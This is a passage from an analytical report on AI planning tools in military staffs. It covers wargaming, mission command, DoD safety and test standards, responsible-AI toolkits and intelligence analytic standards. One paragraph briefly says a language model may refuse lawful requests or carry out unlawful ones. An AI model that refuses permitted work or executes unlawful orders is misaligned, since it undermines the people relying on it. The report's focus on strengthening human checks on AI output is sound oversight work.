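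The comparison was with other software, so it cannot show whether a human staff plans better with the tool. StarCraft also supplies the software with accurate information, so the software does not have to account for the possibility that a report about the enemy is a week old.

In July 2026, soldiers used COA-GPT at Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin in California. Leaders at several levels could direct the system's agents by drawing on a shared map, which the researchers hoped would reduce misunderstandings and mental workload. The aim was to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). The laboratory issued that account during the experiment and included no results.

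The laboratory says future work will examine how generative AI changes the duties of planning staffs and which mental skills planners will need. A doctrine writer would want those questions answered first. Measuring a staff's speed doesn't answer them, because a staff that never opens its sources will finish sooner than one that checks them.

Other research is mostly exploratory. Pfaff and Hickey (2025), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies into Common Operating Picture*, examine how AI could speed up the development of courses of action in joint planning. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* uses case studies of decision support in Army and joint fires, and includes a recommendation on getting feedback from operations to software engineers. Neither approach replaces an experiment that compares staffs with and without the tool by counting how many planted errors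 reach the commander.

### One tool on both sides of the wargame

Doctrine relies on wargaming more than any other check to expose a bad plan. The staff plays out an action, the enemy's reaction and its own counteraction, and notes where the plan fails. A language model can play the enemy faster than an intelligence officer can, but the same tool may also have written the plan.

Suppose the brigade's main force needs 20 hours to pass the crossing. In the simulation, the artillery cuts the bridge, and the tool, now simulating the enemy, generates a repair by enemy engineers. It takes the repair time from the same week-old report, so the bridge reopens after 36 hours and the plan succeeds. If the repair really takes 12 hours, enemy armour will cross while the brigade is still on the road.

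This wargame could still catch other faults. If the plan puts two battalions on one narrow road, or requires more shells than the brigade has, the staff will see the problem when they play out the turns. They will not see an error in the repair time, because the plan and the enemy's response both use the same figure.

Repeating the wargame doesn't help much. If one check misses a false assumption half the time, three independent checks would all miss it one time in eight. But if all three take the repair time from the same report, they will all catch the error or all miss it, and the chance of missing it stays at one half. The staff could show the commander three successful wargames but would have no more evidence than after the first. A second company's model would have the same weakness if it used the same report.

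Human staffs had this problem before AI, because the intelligence officer who supplied the 36 hours would often have played the enemy too. But that officer might remember how old the report was, and might behave differently when trying to beat the plan. In *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau worries that operators may increasingly "validate model logic rather than independently challenge it". He wants doctrine to give human judgment precedence over AI recommendations.

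Precedence alone would not have exposed the repair time, since nobody on the staff disagreed with it. A small change to the wargame could have exposed it. Before seeing the plan, the intelligence officer would write down how quickly enemy engineers could repair the bridge and how old the evidence was. The enemy player, human or machine, would then have to use that repair time.

Because the tool is fast, the staff could have it replay the attack with repair times from 6 to 48 hours. They might find that the plan fails whenever the bridge reopens in less than 20 hours. The commander would then know how wrong the 36-hour estimate could be before the attack failed, and could ask the engineers whether a repair that fast was possible.

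## Mission command and commander's intent applied to AI tools

Many armies have long delegated judgment through mission command, in which a commander states the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. Some military writers want to direct AI in the same way. If that works, armed forces already have a tested method for delegating judgment to AI and know how to teach it.

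### What mission command assumes about subordinates

The main American text is the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019), which appears to be the current edition. It starts from the view that war is too uncertain for any plan to cover every case, and that the people closest to the fighting often understand it best. Commanders therefore issue a commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the situation they want at its end. Subordinates may depart from the plan when it no longer fits, as long as they stay within the intent.

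The manual lists seven principles, and each assumes something about the subordinate.

| Principle | What it calls for | What it assumes about the subordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Training and experience, which the commander keeps assessing | Past performance is a guide to the next task |
| Mutual trust | Confidence that grows through shared experience | Can earn the commander's trust and trusts the commander in return |
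| Shared understanding | A common doctrine, language and view of the situation | Has a similar professional education and will voice disagreement |
| Commander's intent | A brief statement of purpose and end state | Can work out what the purpose requires in a case nobody foresaw |
| Mission orders | Orders that give the result and leave out the method | Knows how to do the work |
| Disciplined initiative | Action within the intent when orders no longer fit | Notices that they no longer fit, and reports back |
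| Risk acceptance | Taking risks for a worthwhile gain | Weighs danger sensibly and can act without certainty |

Commanders can delegate authority under this system but not responsibility. They must still check on their subordinates and answer for what those subordinates do.

### The argument for extending it to AI

The case for using the same method with AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Commanders already delegate judgment to people they cannot watch.
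2. They do so by stating a purpose and limits.
3. An AI tool can be given a purpose and limits.
4. So mission command can also govern delegation to an AI tool.

Michael (2020), an Air Force major, made an early version of this argument in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He thought the seven principles of mission command could help commanders decide how far to trust a weapon and how much initiative to allow it. He conceded that people are more likely than machines to grasp a commander's guidance, and he preferred a person's spoken acknowledgement of an order to "a blinking green light".

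At a 2019 symposium, Benjamin Jensen, a professor at the Marine Corps University, asked whether moving choices from people to algorithms was "fundamentally irreconcilable" with mission command (C4ISRNET, *One key to artificial intelligence on the battlefield*, 2019). By 2025 he thought the two could work together. *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) describes a soldier who gives a swarm of drones an objective, a wider purpose and some limits. The software could reply with an estimate of whether the mission is feasible. Jensen and Kwon add that the soldier and the algorithm must share a set of "contextual reference points", and they want the Army to build an inventory of these as data.

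### Objections to the premises

The first premise leaves out how commanders choose whom to trust. They delegate according to a subordinate's abilities and experience, which they have usually seen in training. A tool can build up a record too, but DoD's rapid replacement of models would keep that record short. After 50 plans without a serious error, a version's true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6 percent. If a new version arrived every month, a staff making ten plans a month would have only ten plans by which to judge each version. Even if none of the ten had a serious error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 26 percent.

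Doctrine allows some trust without a track record. In large-scale combat, units change hands so quickly that commanders have to assume new teams have basic competence, because all of them trained to a common standard. The Army could treat a new model the same way if every version had to pass a standard set of planning problems. A test team could run a model through hundreds of problems in the time a lieutenant needs for one.

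Commanders delegate to a platoon leader partly because the platoon leader can see the ground. This reason applies to some machines more than others. A drone cut off by jamming may have the only current view of a river. The brigade's planning tool works only from the same reports as the staff, so there is less reason to give it freedom of action.

Fazekas (2023) disputes the second premise in *Mission Command and Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that mission command cannot be fully applied if any of its principles is missing. A purpose and limits are only part of mission command. John Boyd, the American fighter pilot and strategist, described the German version as a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and receives wide freedom in return. Boyd, quoted in *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, said its secret lay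 in "what's unstated". Officers with the same training could leave a great deal out of their orders, and they could ask when something was unclear.

A human subordinate must also refuse a clearly unlawful order. A language model can decline requests, but its developers' choices largely determine which ones. It may refuse a lawful request or carry out an unlawful one. The armed forces may not want it to refuse any request at all. In the dispute over Anthropic's contract, DoD treated a possible refusal by the company's model as a danger to operations.

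Accountability is even harder to transfer. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* points out that a court can punish a commander but not a robot. The article also acknowledges that people misunderstand each other's orders and break laws, so relying on a human subordinate does not guarantee good conduct.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) gives an example from his own service. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of Army Rangers in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated an approaching enemy. He authorised his men to fire, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

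Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but he opposes letting it make the lethal decision in ground combat. His account supports the objection about accountability better than the one about judgment. Shared training and mutual trust did not prevent the mistake, and may have made the matching reports more convincing. But a person took responsibility for it immediately, which no software could have done.

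The third premise depends on what "given" means. Anyone can type a purpose into a language model, but the premise requires the tool to work out what that purpose calls for in circumstances the commander did not mention. A model can ask questions if instructed to, so the complaint that a machine can't seek clarification is weaker than it was in 2020, but the model still has to recognise that an order is unclear. Jensen and Kwon's condition about shared reference points therefore assumes much of what they need to prove.

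### The tool's user as the subordinate

One reply is to apply mission command only to the person who uses the tool. The commander gives the intent to the planner, who has the training, can ask questions and can be disciplined. The tool is treated as equipment, like a map or a calculator. This keeps all seven principles, but it gives the planner no guidance on directing a tool that can write the whole plan.

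Another reply is to treat the tool as part of the staff, which advises but does not command. That suits the brigade's tool, which only proposes plans. But Army doctrine also lets commanders delegate decisions to staff members, so calling the tool "staff" does not settle what it may decide. A headquarters would still have to state that the tool may draft and recommend but not issue orders, move units or change a priority. Neither reply covers a drone that has lost contact and must act, where the rules for autonomous weapons matter more than the rules for staffs.

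### An intent statement and two plans

Suppose the brigade's commander writes this intent, and the planner gives it to the tool:

> The purpose of this attack is to open the way for the division, which follows in four days. Enemy armour must not cross the bridge while our main force passes. At the end, the main force holds the ridge beyond the crossing, and the enemy's tanks are still on the far bank.

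The tool proposes two plans. In the first, artillery knocks out one span of the bridge. A drone watches the gap, and some of the guns stay ready to fire on repair crews until the main force has passed. In the second, missiles destroy the bridge's piers as well. Repairs would then take weeks, so the brigade needs neither the drone nor the guns at the crossing.

Both plans satisfy every sentence of the intent, but the division means to cross the river on that bridge. Its engineers can replace a missing span in a day, while new piers would take weeks. The second plan gets the brigade to the ridge but blocks the route the brigade was supposed to open.

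The second plan may also look better in a briefing because it uses fewer forces and no longer depends on the doubtful 36-hour repair estimate. A staff that had just learned to distrust that estimate might choose the plan for the second reason.

An officer who had read the division's order would probably see the problem. The Army expects each commander's intent to fit within the intents of the two levels above, so the officer should know what the division wants. The tool would also need the division's order, and would have to connect "open the way" with the bridge. A tool with the right documents might avoid the mistake, which a careless lieutenant could also make. The case illustrates how the error can happen but is not evidence of how often it does.

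The commander could add "leave the piers standing". That would fix this case, but the division may need other things too, such as a fuel depot or a road through a village. Under Army doctrine, an intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. A brief paragraph is enough for officers because they can fill in what it omits. A tool may need a second, longer document listing what the commander would expect any officer to know.

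### Whether AI will centralise command

Some military writers worry more that AI will tempt commanders to micromanage than about how a tool interprets their intent. Air University's *Mission Command*, a collection of research summaries, includes the argument that live battlefield data makes senior officers feel compelled to step in when a junior commander departs slightly from what they expect. Junior commanders then become less used to deciding for themselves.

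Defence in Depth's *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command* (2015) questioned this fear because a senior commander's attention is limited. It suggested that subordinates might instead restrain themselves because they expect to be watched. Limited attention is a weaker safeguard now, because software could watch 100 platoons at once and alert a general whenever one left its planned route.

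Colonel Adam Ropelewski argues in the Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026) that AI can strengthen mission command by giving leaders a better shared picture and less routine work. He sees trusted junior leaders as an American advantage that the Army should preserve, but he worries that they will default to the algorithm's advice and stop talking to their commanders. Power could then become centralised without any general intending it, because every platoon leader would be following the same software.

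*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* is also optimistic, proposing that AI condense data so that commanders can make clearer decisions. In *The Battle Is Won in the Decision, Not in the Data*, Army officers Shackelford and Lilly (2026) agree that AI can speed up decisions, but they insist that leaders must remain "the fulcrum" of command and challenge their own assumptions.

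*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* expects pressure both to centralise and to decentralise command. A seemingly complete picture of the battlefield may tempt headquarters to take control, while jamming and cyberattacks favour units that can decide for themselves with software they carry. The outcome would then depend on what each army permits and rewards. This view is plausible, but there is little evidence to test it. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, note that the Army has tried generative AI in planning and command exercises for several years, yet describe its true effect on human decision-making as "unexplored".

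The Army has also had trouble practising mission command without AI. A review of 52 Army War College student papers, described in the college's journal War Room, identified excessive bureaucracy in peacetime units as one obstacle. An officer who has rarely been free to act on a commander's intent will have little experience to draw on when stating intent to a machine.

### What staffs can practise

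Even if the analogy between a tool and a subordinate fails, instructors can still turn parts of mission command into drills. The easiest drill is to write down the tool's limits before it starts work. For the bridge, the planner might list what the plan must leave intact, which forces it may not use, and how old a report may be. An instructor can then compare the list with the division's order and count what the planner left out.

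Staffs can also set conditions under which a planning tool must stop and ask. The tool should stop because a short delay at headquarters usually does less harm than a plan built on a misunderstanding. This reverses the Army's rule for people, under which a subordinate who is unsure whether to call the commander or seize a fleeting opportunity should act if the action fits the intent. The staff could require the tool to stop if two orders conflict, if a source is too old, or if a plan would destroy something that a higher headquarters intends to use. Trainers could create each condition in an exercise and record whether the tool stops and whether the planner deals with the warning.

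The most useful drill is a briefing in which someone checks how the tool has interpreted the commander's intent. The Army's manual gives an example from the American Civil War that can serve as a model. On 4 April 1864, General Ulysses S. Grant told General William T. Sherman what he wanted done, left the method to him, and asked to see his plan. Six days later Sherman wrote back that he would keep the opposing army too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union force. The reply showed Grant that Sherman understood how his campaign served the larger one.

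A language model can paraphrase a commander's intent fluently and still propose the wrong plan. Before the tool drafts anything, the planner should therefore ask it what the division will need after the attack and what kind of plan would satisfy the wording of the intent but defeat its purpose. The planner then checks the answers against the division's order, and later the finished plan against both.

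The Army already grades many tasks with training and evaluation outlines, and *The Science and Art of Command* (From the Green Notebook, 2022) recommends them for assessing a subordinate's competence. An outline for this briefing could require the planner to find a planted conflict between the plan and the division's order. Ropelewski suggests that staff at the Army's combat training centres assess how heavily units rely on AI, and they could run the same test. They would have to change the conflict each time, because a unit that had already seen the bridge case would check the piers and might miss the fuel depot.

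## What engineering standards and toolkits require for users

Engineers decide whether a tool displays its assumptions long before a staff can practise questioning them. In the bridge case, a developer left the date of the intelligence report off the page that compares the three plans. Engineering standards or toolkits might have prevented that. Standards bind a manufacturer once a contract cites them, while toolkits are mostly sets of questions that a project team answers about its own work.

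### Designing for the person at the screen

Human-systems integration is the engineering discipline that fits a system to the abilities, workload and training of its users. DoD Instruction 5000.95, issued in 2022, sets the policy for it. The policy covers the design of displays and controls, how many people a system needs, what skills they must have and how the services train them. According to the Department of War, the goal is to get the best performance from people and equipment together while keeping down the cost of owning the system. DoD requires programs to start planning for this early. An inspector can check that a program has a plan, but even a good plan does not guarantee that users will notice the tool's errors.

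The detailed requirements come from standards. Risser and Lacson (2015) say the amount of policy, standards and guidance in this field is itself a challenge. The documents they list include the two main military standards, MIL-STD-1472 and MIL-STD-46855.

Much of the design standard, MIL-STD-1472, consists of measurements that an inspector can check with a ruler or a gauge, such as the size of letters on a display or the force needed to move a lever. Two of its long-standing provisions matter more for decision aids. One limits a display to the information operators need to act or decide. The other requires that operators be able to see at once that a display has failed.

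A designer could use the first provision to argue for showing the report's date, since the commander needs it to judge the 36-hour estimate, or for leaving it out as clutter, since the planner can find it with one click. The second provision doesn't help, because the display was working properly when it showed an outdated number.

MIL-STD-46855 covers the design process. It requires a manufacturer to analyse the tasks people will perform with a system, and the critical ones in more detail. For each critical task, the manufacturer records the information the person needs, the information the system provides, the decision the person makes and the action that follows.

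This analysis could have caught the fault in the brigade's tool. The planner needs the repair time and the age of the evidence, but the comparison page provides only the repair time. An engineer who listed what the planner needs beside what the page provides would see the gap, but only if they had treated "judge the repair estimate" as a critical task. If the task were "choose a plan", the lists might contain only the three plans and their scores.

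DoD also uses industry standards. SAE International's *Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023) lists contractors' duties as numbered "shall" statements so that a program office can adapt the list to its project. The numbering makes it easy to check whether a contractor has performed a duty, but also easy to remove a duty from the contract. Another industry standard rates a design's readiness for human use from 1 to 9. A design can reach the upper levels only after tests with representative users, though the program still has to decide how well those users must perform.

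All these standards work best when DoD pays for a new design. The companies behind the models on GenAI.mil had already designed their chatbots for the public, so DoD has more influence over the pages and warnings it builds around the chatbots than over the chatbots themselves.

### How the safety standard classes software that informs a person

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a standard for finding and reducing hazards in military systems, includes techniques for software. According to a passage quoted by LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, engineers cannot estimate the reliability of software the way they do for hardware. The standard therefore relies on how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has, with five categories of control. The examples in the table are invented.

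| Category | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, and nobody can detect a fault and intervene in time | A gun that fires before anyone could stop it |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays a warning on which an operator must act immediately | An alarm that tells a crew to stop a gun |
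| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies critical information for decisions, with several independent safeguards | A launcher that waits for an officer's approval and separately checks for friendly troops |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information for an operator's decision, but the operator does not have to act to prevent harm | A map that suggests safe areas for storing ammunition |
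| 5. No safety impact | Controls nothing dangerous and supplies no safety information | A program that schedules leave |

Engineers combine the category with the severity of the possible harm to get a criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 is the most serious. A possible death counts as catastrophic.

| Category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
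| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the minimum amount of safety work. At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. They can skip the code analysis at index 2, and the design analysis as well at index 3. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires no safety work. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives programs further guidance on this work.

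A program can leave required tasks unfinished if someone accepts the risk. According to a briefing from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), engineers assign a risk level to any hazard whose required tasks are incomplete. Unfinished work at index 1 means a high risk, which goes to the service's acquisition executive. At index 3 it means a medium risk, which the program manager can accept.

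Adding a human check can therefore reduce both the testing required and the seniority of the person who accepts the risk. Suppose software picks targets and fires a weapon that could kill friendly troops, and nobody has time to intervene. The software belongs in category 1 and has an index of 1. The developer then adds an approval button. If the engineers decide that the software now only informs an officer's decision, they might move it to category 4, and the index becomes 3. They no longer have to analyse the design or the code, even though the targeting software has not changed.

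On a strict reading, the button should get less credit. Category 3 requires several independent safeguards, and an officer who sees only the tool's display is hardly independent of the tool. If the tool labels a friendly truck as an enemy one, the officer sees the same label and has nothing to check it against. An officer with a separate video feed and time to watch it could be an independent safeguard. The categories leave engineers to decide which kind of officer their system will have.

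Suppose the tool gets 20 of every 1,000 recommendations wrong. Officers who catch 95 percent of the errors would let one through, but if they are tired or hurried and catch only 30 percent, they would let 14 through. A careful program could keep the software in the higher class until tests showed how many errors officers catch at the pace expected in war. The standard's method allows this, but it would add work that the program could otherwise avoid.

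AI also makes some of the required code analysis less useful. An engineer can read the code of an ordinary program and find the line that causes a fault. A language model may have billions of parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and most have no meaning that an engineer could check. Analysing the code around the model still helps, but it reveals little about why the model labelled a truck as a tank. Tests of the whole system, including its users, therefore matter more.

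The brigade's planning tool might not go through this process at all, because it controls no hardware and safety engineers usually deal with accidents rather than losses to enemy action. If the engineers put the tool in category 5, nobody has to test it for safety, even though an attack based on its 36-hour estimate could kill more soldiers than a faulty gun.

### Measuring users and software together

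The Department of Defense (DoD) tests systems in two main ways. Developmental testing takes place while engineers can still change the design. In operational testing, typical users operate the system in realistic conditions to find out whether it works for them. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems and has the most detailed requirements about users. It requires the military services' test agencies to evaluate the points in the left column below. The right column gives hypothetical tests for software that finds tanks in drone images.

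| What testers must evaluate | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including outside its expected limits | Show users a snowy field and have them predict whether the software will find the tank |
| Whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour | Make the software label a bus as a tank and record whether users reject it |
| "The existence of confidence" between user and system | Give users a questionnaire after the exercise |
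| Usability | Time how long users take to open the original image |
| The instructions and resources that users receive | Give a new user only the instructions and watch them switch the software off |
| How effective people and software are as a team | Compare users with and without the software on the same images |

The second row is close to a test of judgment, since the user has to notice that something is wrong and act on it. The manual doesn't specify how many bad outputs users must catch, so each test agency needs to choose a number.

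The wording on confidence is weaker, because a crew that trusted a bad tool could meet the requirement. The manual also includes the user's ability to interpret the system's decisions, which helps, but a user can understand an explanation and still accept a wrong answer.

The manual also defines "workload" as how much work the system can handle, whereas human-factors specialists normally use the word for the demands a task places on a person. A test team could therefore report that software processed 1,000 images an hour without recording whether its operator could keep up. Elsewhere, the manual calls for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments" of operators, so a good team would also measure the demands on the operator.

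The manual is stricter about data. Testers must keep a separate set of test data that developers never see, and it must include examples unlike those in training. The test strategy must also include a "model card", a short document on the model's abilities and limits. If operators were given the card, they could use it to learn where the tool tends to fail.

The manual doesn't apply to generative AI, so it doesn't cover the brigade's language-model tool, though it does cover older software that recognises tanks. DoD intends to update the manual when test procedures for generative AI mature.

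The guidance for developmental testers is advisory. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends testing "calibrated trust", a better target than the manual's "existence of confidence". It also recommends that testers help write requirements and check that they can build a workable test for each one. It likewise leaves generative AI to a later edition. In September 2025, the department followed it with the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, which includes Directive 3000.09 among its policies.

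### What the usual measures would miss

Testers already have standard questionnaires for several of these things. The most common measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index, on which users rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. For usability, many teams use the System Usability Scale, which has ten statements and gives a score from 0 to 100. A score of about 68 is average.

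Trust scales work in a similar way. A widely used scale from 2000 has 12 statements about things like whether the system is reliable or deceptive. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that supports the Pentagon's test office, later developed a nine-statement scale. Some statements cover how well users think they understand the system, and the rest cover how well they think it performs.

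The flawed page in the bridge case could do well on all three kinds of questionnaire. It shows a map, three arrows and a single number, so commanders would probably find it easy to use. Their workload would be low because they would have nothing to check. They might also trust it, since it looks clear and has never visibly failed. If the developer added dates, warnings and a box to tick, workload would rise and the usability score might fall, even though the page would be safer.

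Testers can learn more from the questionnaires by changing the tool, for example by giving one group of planners the normal version and another a version that uses old reports. If both groups gave the same trust score, the testers would know that planners' trust didn't respond to the difference in quality. Testers could also ask about road distances and repair times separately.

Team performance is harder to measure, but it is closer to what a commander needs to know. Testers need to measure how well people do alone, how well the tool does alone, and how well they do together on the same set of problems. If planners get 70 of 100 estimates right, the tool 80, and the two together 78, the tool has helped the planners, but the planners have made the tool's results slightly worse. A test that compared only planners with and without the tool would show eight more correct estimates, but not that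 the tool does better alone.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office

The services run most operational tests themselves. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the tests of major programs and others on its list. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth reduced the office's authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30, removed all but one of its senior executive posts and ended contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In the memo ordering the cuts, he projected savings of $300 million a year and said the changes would improve the forces' readiness and efficiency. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) put the budget cut at almost 80 percent.

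The office has since recovered some of its staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives a breakdown by area that adds up to 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The May figure is lower than the 126 that Military Times reported, and the reason for the difference is unclear. On either count, the office was well below its former size in January 2026.

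The number of programs the office oversees also fell, for several reasons, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO found that the staff cuts limit "the depth and breadth of oversight" the office can provide. The office also lost normal access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped.

The cuts did not repeal the manual on AI testing, so the services' test agencies still have to evaluate users, but someone outside the service is less likely to question a weak test. Outside scrutiny is weakest for prototypes and systems that DoD wants to field quickly through its "middle tier of acquisition." In February 2026, the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 such programs, and its staff worried that the services might use this route to avoid some tests. A decision aid that a unit builds in a few weeks on GenAI.mil would probably never reach the list.

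### A walk through the CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit

The CDAO released its toolkit in November 2023. CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023) presents it as a key product of the 2022 plan for carrying out DoD's AI principles. It is voluntary, and a team uses it to assess its own project. The main part is an assessment called SHIELD, which has six steps, as Akin Gump's *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit* (2023) describes. A team that was building the brigade's planning tool might use them like this:

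1. *Set foundations.* The team lists the laws, policies and ethical principles that apply and writes down its concerns. A planner on the team points out that an old report could mislead a commander.
2. *Hone operationalizations.* The team turns the concern into something it can measure, such as whether planners notice a source that is more than 48 hours old.
3. *Improve and innovate.* A developer puts the date beside every estimate.
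4. *Evaluate status.* The team tests the new page with planners and decides whether it has dealt with the concern.
5. *Log for traceability.* Someone records the test, the result and the decision.
6. *Detect.* After fielding, the team keeps checking, for example when a new language model replaces the old one.

If nobody raises the age of reports in the first step, the team can honestly complete the other five without ever testing for it. The toolkit also leaves the team to set the 48-hour figure and the share of planners who must notice.

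The testing stage offers a second chance to find the problem. For this stage, CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* includes a question about whether end users can "appropriately understand how outputs are produced and what they mean". The question begins with "if applicable". A team could answer yes because its planners know that the tool summarises reports, even if none of them looks at the dates.

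A more useful item requires the team to consider whether it has tested the system against human error and misuse. The team could give planners a plan that depends on a week-old report and count how many send it to the commander unchanged. That would be a real test of the page, though a team might also satisfy the item by testing what happens when someone types a wrong grid reference.

CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* includes end users among the people who work together on the assessment, alongside program managers, developers, buyers and lawyers. This improves on documents that only describe users. But a planner who helps answer the questions is giving an opinion, and probably knows the tool better than the people who will use it in the field. The team still needs to test people who had no part in building the tool.

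The CDAO also promised a guide to red-teaming human-machine teams, which means deliberately looking for ways that people and software fail together. The guide was due "in the near future", but it is unclear whether it has appeared. The toolkit links to software tools as examples, and the CDAO's *RAI Tools List* warns that personnel still need normal approval before using them.

In September 2025, the office was working to make the toolkit quicker to use. Johnson (2025), who then led the CDAO's Responsible AI team, presented a version for rapid deployment that shows only the most essential questions, filters them by a person's role, and links them to other standards, including MIL-STD-882E. The filter saves a lawyer from answering questions about data pipelines, but a developer might finish without considering the planner at all, depending on which questions the office treats as essential.

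The toolkit was still available in February 2026, on systems for public data and for controlled unclassified information. The CDAO described it as a "Minimum Viable Product", meaning a basic version that it would keep improving. The toolkit's text had by then changed from "DoD" to "DoW", so someone was maintaining it.

### Other toolkits

The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into DoD, published its Responsible AI Guidelines in 2021. They divide a project into planning, development and deployment, with a worksheet for each phase. During planning, the team identifies the end users and others the system may affect. It also defines the task, chooses numerical measures of performance and establishes a baseline. For the brigade's tool, a good baseline would be the number of false assumptions that a staff catches without AI. The guidelines do not require this baseline,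 so the team could compare the tool only with older software.

The CDAO issued a generative AI version of its toolkit in December 2024. The operational test manual excludes generative AI, so planning tools based on language models are subject only to voluntary guidance, while image-recognition software must be tested.

Australia's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, published in 2021 after a 2019 workshop in Canberra, is a technical report by Australian defence scientists and others, not government policy. It offers a checklist, a risk matrix and, for riskier projects, a more formal plan that a contractor prepares. One of the checklist's six main items directly concerns users. For that item, the team explains how the AI works with its human operators so that their decisions are effective and ethical, and how misuse will be prevented.

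An explanation like this is easier to write than to test. A team could state that "the planner reviews all sources" without checking whether this happens. The risk matrix demands more because the team must name each risk, the action that will reduce it and the person responsible. For example, an entry on old intelligence reports would assign a particular engineer to add the date. It is unclear how many teams in either country still use these documents.

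### What a pass mark could look like

None of these standards and toolkits appears to set a pass mark for how well people must judge an AI system's output. The many numbers in MIL-STD-1472 apply to equipment and displays. The operational test manual comes closest, because it requires testers to evaluate whether users recognise unexpected behaviour. An agency could easily add a pass mark to that requirement.

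Suppose a test agency requires planners to catch at least 80 percent of serious errors. It plants 11 errors in a set of plans, and a planner catches all 11. A planner whose true rate was only 80 percent would do that by luck about nine times in 100, so the result is good evidence that the planner meets the requirement. To allow one miss with about the same assurance, the agency would need to plant 18 errors.

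The agency would also need a limit on false alarms, since a planner who rejected every estimate would catch every error. It could add 50 sound estimates and allow the planner to reject no more than five of them. With the 11 planted errors, the test would have 61 items and take one planner about five hours at five minutes per item.

That is feasible once, but DoD plans to replace its models often. A headquarters could test a few planners whenever the model changed and repeat the test for everyone only if those few caught fewer errors than before.

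## Analyst judgment in intelligence standards

US intelligence agencies grade written judgments against common criteria, which makes their system the closest precedent for a pass mark for human judgment. Congress required such evaluations in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, issued the criteria in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 and revised them in 2015. Even many critics consider the criteria an improvement on what came before, according to the National Intelligence University (2024).

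### The standards in ICD 203

Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards:

1. Describe the quality and credibility of the sources.
2. Express and explain uncertainty.
3. Separate information from assumptions and judgments.
4. Analyse alternatives.
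5. Be relevant to the reader and address the implications.
6. Argue clearly and logically.
7. Explain any change from earlier judgments.
8. Make accurate judgments.
9. Use visual information where it helps.

The directive is most precise about probability. Analysts who express it in words must use these terms:

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
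| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

The table has no term for 0 or 100 percent, so an analyst cannot use it to claim certainty.

The directive separates likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how good the grounds for the judgment are. Someone who has tossed a coin 1,000 times and someone who has never seen it may both put the chance of heads at 50 percent, but the first has much better grounds. Analysts must not state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. An editor can enforce that rule easily, but analysts use the confidence levels inconsistently, which the National Intelligence University attributes to the directive's failure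 to define them. The 2015 text lists what confidence may rest on, such as the quantity and quality of sources, but gives no test for telling "moderate" from "high".

Analysts should also state any assumption their argument depends on, such as the 36-hour repair time in the bridge case, and explain what would change if it were wrong.

ODNI's companion directive ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires an endnote wherever a specific part of the analysis depends on a source. The endnote must include the source's originator and date. If the information is much older than the source that contains it, as when a report published yesterday describes photographs from last week, the analyst must point this out.

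ICD 206 applies only to types of finished product that agencies designate and send to outside readers, so it would not cover a brigade's internal plan.

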